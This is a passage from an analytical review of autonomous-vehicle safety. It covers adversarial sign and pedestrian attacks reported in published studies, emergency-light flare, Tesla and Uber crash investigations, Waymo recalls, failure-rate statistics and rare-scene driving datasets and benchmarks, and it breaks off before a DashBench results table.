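*CriticalScenes* (2026) reconstructs ordinary recorded drives in three dimensions and inserts another road user on a dangerous course. Of 1,060 attempts in 53 scenes, 979 produced a physically feasible threat. The inserted road users were detectable in more than 95% of unobstructed views at 5 to 35 metres. Detectability matters because a planner may hit a badly drawn car only because it was badly drawn. After training on the new scenes, a planner called SparseDrive collided in 28.2% of runs in NeuroNCAP,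 a photorealistic driving simulator, down from 52.7%. How much the training helped in the simulator depended on the planner's design.

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) instead searches for scenes that are dangerous for one particular planner, and pairs each with a safe way out. Training on 50 such scenes cut SparseDrive's collision rate in NeuroNCAP from 28.0% to 12.2%, and that of another planner, DiffusionDrive, from 37.5% to 19.2%. These results can't show whether this method is better than the one in *CriticalScenes*, because SparseDrive's starting rates in the two papers are too different. When DiffusionDrive was trained on the scenes generated for SparseDrive, its collision rate fell by only 6.7 percentage points instead of 18.3. Many of the generated corner cases were therefore specific to one planner, much as the weakest adversarial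 examples are often specific to one set of weights.

It is still unclear how often failures in generated scenes recur on real roads. Both studies measured collisions in a simulator, so they show only that training on one kind of artificial scene helps in another. A generated scene that looks realistic to people may also cause failures that a real road would not. Compression that people could hardly see made Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network do far worse on noisy photographs. A diffusion model could leave equally faint traces, and a planner might react to those traces instead of to the snow.

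A direct test would compare a model's errors in generated fog with its errors on recordings of the same roads in real fog. Even a small set of matched recordings would let engineers estimate what share of the generated failures would also occur in real fog before they retrain a planner on thousands of them.

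## Road vehicles: when a misread scene becomes unsafe driving

A single wrong output, such as a pedestrian missed in one image, usually does not make a car drive unsafely. Driving becomes dangerous if the error lasts until the car is too close to stop, or if the software responds badly to something the sensors detected correctly. Altered road signs, which are dangerous only if the car keeps misreading them, are the most closely studied example of the first problem. Several recent recalls of driverless taxis concern the second, in which cars detected a hazard but kept driving.

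### Altered signs, from one classifier to four commercial cars

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers resembling graffiti on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their paper, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, reports that a sign classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen in 84.8% of the video frames. The classifier was fragile for the same reasons as the photograph classifiers described earlier, but the stickers had to keep working as the distance and angle changed. The researchers had trained the classifier themselves, and no car acted on its output. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs could consistently fool the sign recognition in a commercial car.

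Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They reproduced three published methods of hiding a sign from a detector. Manufacturers don't disclose their detectors, so the researchers prepared each attack on two public ones and hoped it would also work on the cars. One car recognised both stop signs and speed-limit signs, and the others recognised one or the other, which made five pairs of car and sign. With three methods and two public detectors, this gave 30 combinations, and the researchers ran each one three times.

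The cars recognised every unaltered sign. They also recognised the altered sign every time in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, both involving a stop sign and the same car, the attack hid the sign in all three runs. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks carried over to an unfamiliar detector. The original rates also poorly predicted which attack would work. The method with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, never succeeded, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, worked on one car every time.

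Three runs at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park can't show how often an attack would work at normal speeds or in rain. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They reached that figure by adding up all the sales of five brands, one of which they did not test, and assuming that every model of a brand behaves alike.

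### Cars that remember a sign

One likely reason for the low success rate is that many cars keep a sign in memory after it is out of view. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking software usually drops an object less than three seconds after it disappears from view, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location.

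To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If it works with probability p at each of n independent moments, it succeeds overall with probability

pⁿ

An attack that makes the car detect a sign that isn't there has to work only once, so its probability of success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over ten independent moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds in 35% of cases, while a false sign that works 10% of the time at each moment succeeds in 65%. Real moments are not independent, because a sticker that works in one frame will probably work in the next, so the true figures are closer to the success rate at a single moment. Even so, Wang and colleagues found that accounting for memory reduced the success rates of some published hiding attacks from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the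 detector.

But memory can't explain the whole difference, because the one car without it recognised every altered sign, and the car that two of the attacks fooled had it. The manufacturers' detectors probably also differ too much from the public ones for the attacks to work on them, since an alteration that exploits a quirk of one network may not affect another.

### From missed detections to missed stops

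An earlier study from the same group, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), connected detectors to a tracker, a planner and simulated brakes to examine what happens after detection. A tracker links detections of the same object from one image to the next. With the settings of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, it starts to track an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. If a detector misses a sign in 10% of images at random, the chance that it misses the sign in all of any six given images is one in a million. At a 90% miss rate, the chance is 53%.

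The other important quantity is the stopping distance. A car travelling at speed v that brakes with a constant deceleration a needs

d = v² / (2a)

to stop. With hard braking of 6 metres per second squared, this is about 10 metres from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. If the tracker holds the sign when the car reaches that distance, the car can stop in time, and detections missed later hardly matter.

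The researchers filmed real stop signs, altered using published attack methods, from 45 metres down to 4 metres away, and measured how often each detector missed them in nine distance ranges. A driving simulator then deleted detections at random at those rates. Across five combinations of attack and detector, the average miss rate ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%. The simulated car, driving at 25 to 35 mph, never crossed the stop line.

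The highest of those rates is less impressive than it looks. It belongs to YOLOv2, an old detector that often misses distant signs anyway:

| Distance to the stop sign | Unaltered sign missed | Altered sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% |
| 25–45 m (four ranges) | 100% | 100% |
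| Average of the nine ranges | 66.4% | 71.2% |

The alteration raised the average by less than five percentage points. It had the largest effect within 5 metres, where even a car at 25 mph should already have been braking.

The absence of violations also depended on hard braking. At a gentler 3.4 metres per second squared, stopping from 35 mph takes 36 metres, so the car has to detect the sign much earlier. An attack on a newer detector, YOLOv5, caused no violations at that speed with hard braking. With gentle braking, it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. Autoware stops tracking an object after five missed detections.

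Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the distances at which the car has to react. For YOLOv5, the average miss rate rose from 41.0% to 62.3%, still below the 71.2% in the table, but the car now drove through the stop sign in every run at 35 mph and in 80% of runs at 30 mph. Average miss rate is a poor predictor of unsafe driving because it counts harmless errors as much as dangerous ones.

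Pedestrians were easier to hide at the distances where a car at these speeds has to start braking, between 15 and 35 metres. An existing pattern printed on a T-shirt led to simulated collisions in 47% of runs on average, and a redesigned version led to collisions in 82%. YOLOv2 missed the wearer of the original shirt in more than 85% of frames in that range.

The simulation probably understates the danger in one way, because it deleted each detection independently. A real sticker or shirt tends to cause long runs of misses, which make a tracker drop an object. The simulation also overstates the danger, because the simulated car relied on a camera alone. A map may already contain the stop sign, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, does not depend on the pattern on a shirt.

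Other researchers have tried to score errors by their consequences. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that standard detection scores treat all errors equally, and proposes measuring how much effort the car would need to avoid a collision after each one. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) inserts errors between the perception and control stages of a simulated car. Missed objects, blind areas, phantom objects, delays and errors in an object's direction all significantly raised the odds of a collision. A steady drift in an object's position brought the car closer to other objects but did not significantly raise those odds in the scenario tested.

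*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) uses the planner to choose where the detector looks, by testing which hypothetical objects would change the car's plan. In 465 simulated runs, the car had two collisions that timely braking could have prevented, compared with five to eight for the alternatives. These numbers are too small to rank the methods by safety, and the paper presents the experiment as a test of braking behaviour. Braking could not have prevented most of the collisions on these routes, so better detection alone would not have prevented them either.

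### Emergency lights

Flashing lights can disrupt detectors even when nobody is attacking them. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *PaniCar* after 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. They used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a white Honda Civic fitted with red and blue lights, which were off for 15 seconds and then on for 15. Four public detectors identified the car with a steady confidence above 0.9 while the lights were off, but the confidence of three of them repeatedly dipped below 0.4 once the lights were on. In one pair of frames, the SSD detector's confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.03.

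The researchers found similar swings in footage from seven commercial driver-assistance cameras and a smartphone. Flare from the lamps changes the colours of the car in the image, and the detectors' confidence rises and falls in time with the flashing. With one set of blue lights, both the light and the confidence peaked about 1.3 times a second. The effect was strongest in the dark. For a car 5 metres away, the detector Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence score was 0.59 in darkness and 0.95 in bright daylight.

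The pattern and colour of the lights also affected Faster R-CNN's confidence. Its confidence was above 0.9 in 90% of frames with the blue lights, but fell below 0.4 in 20% of frames with the red and blue lights.

A tracker is more likely to drop a car when the detector's misses cluster in a regular cycle than when the same number of misses occur at random. If a detector misses a car in a random 20% of images, the chance that it misses the car in a given five consecutive images is about one in 3,000. But a light that flashes 1.3 times a second completes a cycle about every 23 images when the camera records 30 images a second. If the detector misses the car for one continuous fifth of each cycle, it misses about five images in a row every time, which is enough for a tracker with Autoware's settings to drop the car. Feldman and colleagues added three different trackers to Faster R-CNN, and none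 made up for the lost detections.

This doesn't establish what caused the 16 crashes. The researchers had no access to Tesla's detector, and they cite driver distraction as a primary cause. However, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, told them it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to emergency lights.

Flare-removal methods made the images cleaner but did not help the detectors much. Feldman and colleagues' method combines flare removal with a second detector trained on images with artificial emergency lights, and also keeps the original detector's results. On two detectors, it raised the average confidence by 0.20 and the lowest confidence by 0.33.

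### Two fatal crashes

Ouyang and colleagues' example of a white trailer matches a crash near Williston, Florida, on May 7, 2016. A truck turned left across a highway, and a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under its trailer without braking, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla gave a similar explanation, saying that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the white trailer against the bright sky.

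The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, gave a different explanation in 2017. Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path, so it gave no warning and did not brake. If so, a darker trailer might have made no difference. Although the system could not handle this common situation, the software let the driver use Autopilot on a road with crossing traffic. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, which it linked to overreliance on the automation.

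On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car with cameras, radar and lidar hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 43 mph, the car was then more than 100 metres away, and hard braking would have stopped it in about 30 metres.

The software's classification of the pedestrian changed between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded her earlier positions when predicting where she would go, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It also had no provision for pedestrians who crossed the road away from a crossing point. When it finally detected that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for another second. Uber had added this delay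 to avoid sudden braking for false alarms. The safety driver had been looking at a phone.

A person pushing a bicycle across a dark road is a fairly rare scene, and the system's changing classification of the pedestrian was a perception error. But the car didn't need to classify her correctly to slow down for her. The more serious faults were the rule that discarded her path and the delay in braking. Having three kinds of sensor didn't protect against either fault, because both occurred after detection.

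### Glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) concerns conditions in which cameras perform badly. FSD steers and brakes, but the driver must supervise it. In mid-2021, Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view has degraded and warn the driver. NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 after four crash reports. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) records that the agency had identified nine crashes by March 2026, one of them fatal.

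In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before impact. In additional crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla judged that an update to the warning software might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have caused under-reporting.

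NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July 2026 letter to Tesla, describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common, and these conditions alter more than a few pixels. The suspected defect is in how the system estimates its own reliability. A detector that can't pick out the car ahead may produce the same output as on an empty road, so something else has to detect that the image is poor. Radar could provide an independent check in some of these conditions, and NHTSA has asked Tesla about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. NHTSA has not yet concluded that there is a defect.

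### Waymo's recalls

Waymo runs driverless taxis that combine cameras with radar and lidar. Its recalls from December 2025 to November 2026 mostly concern how the software handled road scenes.

| Recall | What the car perceived | What it did | Apparent fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | A stopped bus with its warning signals on | Stopped or slowed, then drove on too early | Planning rule |
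| Flooded lanes, May 2026 | Water that might be too deep to cross | Slowed but might not stop | Planning rule |
| Closed freeway lanes, July 2026 | Other hazards, and not always the closure | Drove into roadworks | Missed closures and wrong priorities |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Not always the closure | Entered closed lanes and kept going | Not fully explained; no final remedy yet |
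| Police directing traffic, November 2026 | An officer, until something blocked the view | Did not stay stopped | Handling of a hidden officer |

The school-bus case is the clearest example of a planning fault. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the software has a rule against blocking priority vehicles, such as school buses. In August 2025, a release changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. A car stopped for a school bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and drive on to clear the road. The rule had not caused this problem before the release. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions, and it updated all 3,067 cars by November 17, 2025.

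In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether that update had failed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Most of the violations under review happened after the update.

Flooding exposed a similar gap between detection and response. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that, on faster roads, a car might slow but not stop after detecting a lane that could be impassable. NHTSA notes that Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps as an interim measure. These changes reduce how often the cars encounter floods but don't correct how the cars respond to them.

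Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes freeway incidents that involved failures of both perception and planning. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into planned roadworks. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes under construction. Waymo attributed these entries to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the roadworks, or both. By June 29, it had updated all 3,871 cars to recognise roadworks better, give higher priority to avoiding them, and slow down wherever they detect that they may be in them.

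The problem came back between October 1 and November 6, when eight more cars entered closed lanes. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo updated the software on November 6, but three more cars drove into a coned-off freeway on November 9. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. The November recall covers 4,488 cars, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

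Roadworks are familiar to human drivers, but the layout of cones and signs differs from site to site, so a fix that works for the layouts behind one recall may fail on a new one. The seven cars that entered closed lanes in one region on one day may all have met the same kind of corner case, and engineers need to find the other kinds too.

The other November recall followed a collision. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer from view. The commercial sign-recognition systems described above keep a stop sign in memory until the car has passed it. A similar memory for an officer's last instruction might have helped, although an officer, unlike a sign, can change the instruction while out of sight. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6.

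A simulation in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) had already suggested that planning faults could matter more than perception faults. The driving policy's failure rate had the largest effect on safety, even when the policy had detected the hazard correctly and in time. This result depends on the assumed failure rates, which made perception failures rare. Waymo's recalls are better evidence that planning faults occur on real roads, but they can't establish what proportion of faults are planning faults either, because a recall covers only a known defect.

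### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The 24 freeway entries in the two recalls would not appear in a crash rate, because Claims Journal reports no collisions in the cases behind the November recall, and Waymo's July report on the earlier recall describes none. According to Rivers, Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The cars could have a very low crash rate per mile and still fail repeatedly in particular scenes, especially if those scenes are rare or other road users get out of the way.

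The 95% is the company's own figure, and such a comparison depends on how closely the human benchmark matches the cars' roads, driving times and weather, and on whether it counts the same kinds of crash. An average for all human drivers includes drunk and distracted ones. That is appropriate for estimating the effect on public safety, but it sets a lower standard than a careful, sober driver would. If most of the miles come from city streets, the figure is weak evidence about safety on freeways.

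Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on its true death rate is about 3/n. The fleet would therefore need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is below the human average. Any deaths would raise the required distance.

Calculating a rate from Tesla's nine crashes requires knowing how far cars drove with FSD engaged in poor visibility. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by weather. Even with those figures, a comparison with Waymo would be difficult, because a Tesla driver is supposed to intervene and a Waymo car has no driver.

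A faulty software release can affect thousands of cars within weeks, unlike a human driver's bad habit, which affects one. The school-bus fault appeared after a single release, so the miles driven on earlier software could not have revealed it. Waymo can also send a correction to its whole fleet within about two weeks. A crash rate averaged over several releases therefore describes the fleet's record but may poorly estimate the risk from the version now on the road.

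## Driving data: collecting rare scenes and testing models on them

A fleet has to drive hundreds of millions of miles without a death before its record provides much evidence about its fatality rate. Similarly, passing an ordinary test set of recorded scenes is weak evidence that a model can handle rare scenes, because the set contains very few of them. Engineers therefore search driving logs for unusual scenes and test models on those, and the way they search determines which failures they can find.

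### What a test without failures proves

The 3/n limit used above for road deaths applies to any test without failures. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which that chance is below 5%. The largest remaining p satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and so p ≈ 3/n

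because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to US road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. To show that its death rate was no higher than the human rate of the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes more driving than setting an upper limit on it. A tester has to observe (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

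Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before selling them. Fleets have since grown, and the 4,488 cars in Waymo's November recall would together reach 275 million miles if each drove about 61,000. Company figures for 2024, quoted by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), add up to 39 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. A large fleet could therefore reach 275 million miles, but only after its cars are on public roads.

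A random test set puts only a very loose limit on a model's failure rate in rare scenes. If a kind of scene makes up 0.03% of driving, 10,000 random scenes contain about three examples. Even if a model handles all three, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate for such scenes is 63%. (This comes from the exact formula, since 3/n is a poor approximation when n is 3.) Three hundred examples without a failure would lower the limit to 1%, but finding that many by random sampling would take about a million scenes. The examples also have to be independent, and a thousand frames from one foggy drive provide much less evidence than a thousand frames from different drives.

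### Five levels of unusual scene

Engineers have to decide what to look for before they search for rare scenes. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) sorts corner cases into five levels, ordered from easiest to hardest to detect in theory.

| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Some or all of the pixel values | A leaf on the windscreen, or glare from the setting sun |
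| Domain | The whole setting | A car from continental Europe arrives in Britain, where traffic keeps left |
| Object | A single object | A bear in a residential street |
| Scene | The place or number of familiar objects | A fallen tree on the road, or a demonstration |
| Scenario | A course of events | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer |

The scenario level has three parts. The first covers situations that are risky but familiar, such as overtaking a cyclist. The second covers situations that are harmless but new to the system, such as joining a freeway when the training data did not include it. The third covers situations that are both new and dangerous, such as the person behind the trailer.

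Engineers can use the levels to choose a detection method. A detector can find a bear in a single image, but it needs a sequence of images to recognise a scenario, so many detectors at that level predict the next video frame and compare it with the real one. Breitenstein and colleagues also described their examples in enough detail for a team to stage and record them. A team can also use the levels as a checklist, for example to find that a dataset has many strange objects but no unusual events. The levels don't indicate how often each case occurs or how much harm it could do.

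Schmidt and colleagues object that such examples, including the traffic jam mentioned earlier, reflect what people find difficult and ignore what the training data cover. The objection is only partly fair to Breitenstein and colleagues, who call joining a freeway "novel" because the training data lack it. But engineers can't use their list to check whether a dataset contains a particular case.

### A detector based on the training data

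Schmidt and colleagues' detector has separate parts for unfamiliar objects and for images that are unfamiliar as a whole. For objects, they use two existing segmentation networks, U3HS and Prior2Former (P2F), which also estimate their uncertainty at every pixel. For each of K classes, the network outputs a number κ that grows with the evidence for that class. The uncertainty is

u = K / (κ₁ + κ₂ + … + κ_K)

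With 20 classes and every κ equal to 1, u is 1. If strong evidence for "road" raises that class's κ to 181, the κ values sum to 200 and u falls to 0.1. A cluster of uncertain pixels suggests an object that the network has not learned. Schmidt and colleagues show a few examples where this works and otherwise rely on the networks' original papers.

For whole images, the detector averages the activations in each channel of U3HS's encoder (the part of the network that turns an image into features) over the entire image. This produces a short list of numbers, z, for each image. One version scores a new image by its distance to the 50th-closest training image:

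s = −‖z − z₍₅₀₎‖²

Another version fits a mixture of bell curves to the training images and uses it to measure how dense those images are around z. Both versions resemble the surprise scores used on handwritten digits, but they work without classes and give one score for the whole scene.

Schmidt and colleagues trained the networks on Cityscapes and tested whether the scores could distinguish ordinary Cityscapes images from others. The table gives the AUC for the density version of the score and for a simpler version that averages the pixel uncertainties.

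| Images to distinguish from Cityscapes | Density | Average uncertainty, U3HS | Average uncertainty, P2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fog, rain, snow and night | 0.999 | 0.295 | 0.449 |
| Indian roads | 0.998 | 0.095 | 0.702 |
| A2D2, another driving dataset | 0.999 | 0.370 | 0.185 |
| Cityscapes with artificial rain | 0.991 | 0.446 | 0.497 |
| Cityscapes with artificial fog | 0.845 | 0.502 | 0.660 |

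Average uncertainty does worse than chance in most rows, so the networks are often more certain about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones. The density score is nearly perfect except in fog, but it separates A2D2, which Schmidt and colleagues consider only a minor change, as easily as it separates snow and darkness. The score may therefore reflect a different camera or city as much as difficult conditions. The artificial fog is a fairer test of weather detection because the underlying images are the same.

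Schmidt and colleagues argue that fog is hard to detect only where it does little harm. The AUC for detecting fog rose from 0.678 in the lightest of three fogs, with visibility of roughly 600 metres, to 0.985 in the thickest, at about 150 metres. P2F's segmentation score fell from 75.8 to 68.5 between the same two fogs. The trend supports their argument, but it is based on only three fog levels, and they give no segmentation score without fog for comparison.

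A second experiment in the same paper weakens its argument. It added the same three fogs to Lost and Found, a dataset of small objects left on roads, so that unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar weather occur together. To find 95% of the lost-object pixels, U3HS wrongly flagged 26.1% of the other pixels in clear weather and 45.4% in the lightest fog. The fog detector had an AUC of only 0.605 for that fog, not much better than guessing, so fog that the detector mostly missed still made U3HS much worse at finding objects. P2F was hardly affected, wrongly flagging 16.8% of the other pixels in clear weather and 16.0% in the lightest fog. Whether fog is a harmless corner case therefore depends on the network as well as on the training data.

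### CODA: obstacles that a detector did not recognise

In 2022, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *CODA*, built a set of real corner cases from three existing driving datasets recorded in Germany, Singapore and China. They wanted objects that blocked the car's path, or were about to, and that were either outside the usual classes or unusual examples of them. The Chinese dataset, ONCE, has a million scenes, too many for people to look through, so they filtered it automatically:

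1. Remove the lidar points that belong to the ground, and group the rest into objects.
2. Draw a box around each object in the camera image, leaving out objects that are very small or far away.
3. Discard boxes that mostly cover background, such as buildings or vegetation, according to a segmentation network.
4. Discard boxes that overlap with a car, pedestrian or other common object found by an ordinary detector.

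About a tenth of the scenes remained. People checked those and kept 1,057, or 0.1% of the original million. Li and colleagues also selected 443 scenes by hand from the other two datasets, so CODA has 1,500 scenes and 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes.

Average recall is the share of objects that a detector finds, averaged over stricter and looser requirements for how closely its box must fit. The best detector, RetinaNet, had an average recall of 40.4% on the dataset it was trained on and 12.8% on CODA. A box counted even if the detector mislabelled the object, for example by calling a barrier a car. Under the loosest requirement, that the box overlap the true one by at least half, RetinaNet found 23.2% of CODA's objects. On CODA's pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles alone, its average recall was 27.5%.

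Some of this drop comes from how Li and colleagues chose the scenes. Step 4 removes every object that one good detector recognises, and similar detectors will probably miss many of the remaining objects. RetinaNet's recall was even lower, 10.2%, on the part of CODA that went through this filter. CODA therefore shows that detectors of that time had serious blind spots, but it can't show how often a car would encounter them.

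The filter itself found unusual objects fairly well. On the German scenes, which Li and colleagues had chosen without using the filter, it found 44.9% of large corner cases with a box that overlapped by at least half, compared with 8.3% for Faster R-CNN, an ordinary detector. Lidar can show that something solid is in the way without identifying it.

CODA over-represents solid objects near the car. Traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment make up most of the labelled objects, partly because they appear in rows. Three-quarters of the scenes have clear weather, and only 9% are at night. Some hazards may never have reached the human checkers. Removing the ground points could hide a pothole or a flooded lane, and step 3 might classify a fallen tree as vegetation, though Breitenstein and colleagues give it as an example of a corner case.

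### Waymo's long-tail scenes

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched for difficult situations as well as strange objects. Their dataset is for end-to-end driving models, which go straight from camera images to a planned path. It has 4,021 segments from Waymo's driving logs, each 20 seconds long and filmed by eight cameras. (The paper puts the total at about 12 hours, although 4,021 segments of 20 seconds come to 22.)

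Waymo's software had already labelled the logs with the positions and predicted movements of other road users. Xu and colleagues wrote rules that use those labels to find, for example, a vehicle cutting in aggressively, a cyclist losing control, or roadworks that change the route. They also used Gemini, Google's AI model, to search for particular rare objects. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of those miles, or about 0.03% of the total.

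To check that the scenes were unusual, Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how rare scenes from several datasets were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Waymo's scored highest throughout, averaging about 93 for the rarest tenth. This is weaker evidence than an independent comparison, because a Gemini model had helped choose some of the scenes.

The largest groups of scenes involve intersections, debris and pedestrians. The rules favour hazards that Waymo's software can detect, since a rule about pedestrians cannot pick out a pedestrian the software missed. CODA has almost the opposite bias, because it keeps objects that a detector failed to recognise. Combining the two approaches would cover more kinds of failure than enlarging either dataset.

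Neither dataset matches ordinary driving, so an engineer who wants an overall failure rate has to weight the results by each group's share of driving:

overall rate = 0.0003 × rate in rare scenes + 0.9997 × rate in all other scenes

If a model fails in 10% of the rare scenes, those failures add 0.003 percentage points to its overall failure rate. Failures in ordinary scenes could easily add more, and ruling this out would take about 100,000 ordinary scenes without a failure. A model that passes every rare scene therefore still needs a large test on ordinary scenes.

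### Scoring a planned path

A common score for driving models measures the average distance between the planned path and the path the car took. This score is a poor guide in an emergency, because a driver may be able to either brake or swerve. Xu and colleagues therefore had trained raters judge three possible paths for each scene. A path starts with 10 points and loses two for each fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. At least one of the three paths must score 6 or more.

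The rater feedback score compares a model's path with these three after 3 and 5 seconds. At full speed, a model gets the rater's score if it is within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after 3 seconds, or within 1.8 and 7.2 metres after 5 seconds. For slower cars the limits shrink, down to half that size. Further away, the score falls to

rater's score × 0.1^(r − 1)

where r is the larger of the two errors, each divided by its limit. The model gets the best result from the three paths, averaged over the two times, but never less than 4. Suppose a fast car is 1.5 metres to the side of a path worth 10 points after 3 seconds, and close enough to it after 5. It gets 3.2 for the first time and 10 for the second, an average of 6.6.

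The scores on the 2025 leaderboard were close together. Among the models that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, Poutine scored highest at 7.99, and a simple network called Swin-Trajectory reached 7.54. An average of 7.99 doesn't show how many plans were dangerous. The lowest possible score is 4, so up to a third of the plans could have been far from every acceptable path if the rest were perfect. Poutine was also trained with this score as its reward, so it may have learned the raters' preferences as well as better driving. Across 19 submissions, the score correlated only mildly with the older distance measure.

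The test is also open-loop, so the model never drives. If its plan drifts towards a cyclist, the recording continues as before and the model doesn't have to recover. Researchers still use the dataset. *HERMES* (2026), for instance, adds its own annotations of the rare scenes and uses them to test a driving system built on a vision-language model, which processes both images and text.

### DashBench: can a model explain what went wrong?

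Vision-language models are trained on far more than driving data, so they might recognise a hazard that no driving dataset contains. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models that can process video. Its benchmark, DashBench, has 1,709 dashcam clips in 88 categories. Of the clips, 890 show collisions, such as a truck hitting a motorbike, and 819 show other events, such as a car running a red light.

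All the collision clips come from MM-AU, a collection of accident videos. Collisions make up 93.6% of that collection, so Manalu and colleagues sampled them and added 314 clips without collisions from social media. They therefore chose the share of collisions deliberately, and it does not match real traffic. People also tend to save and share dashcam videos when something dramatic happens, which favours visible accidents over hazards that a driver avoided early. Manalu and colleagues then removed any clip whose event they could not identify from 16 evenly spaced frames, the number the models would get.

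OpenAI's o3 model drafted a description of each event from three frames and the name of the category. One person corrected the draft against the full set of frames, and three others all had to approve it. Each tested model then answered five prompts. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether each answer matched the description on the event's cause, the road users involved and the timing. Its judgements agreed closely with people's (Cohen's kappa of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement).

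The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 25 models. In the fourth prompt, the model had to decide whether the scene was unusual or dangerous and explain why, so that prompt has two scores. LLaVA-OV-RS was the best of seven models specially trained on driving data.

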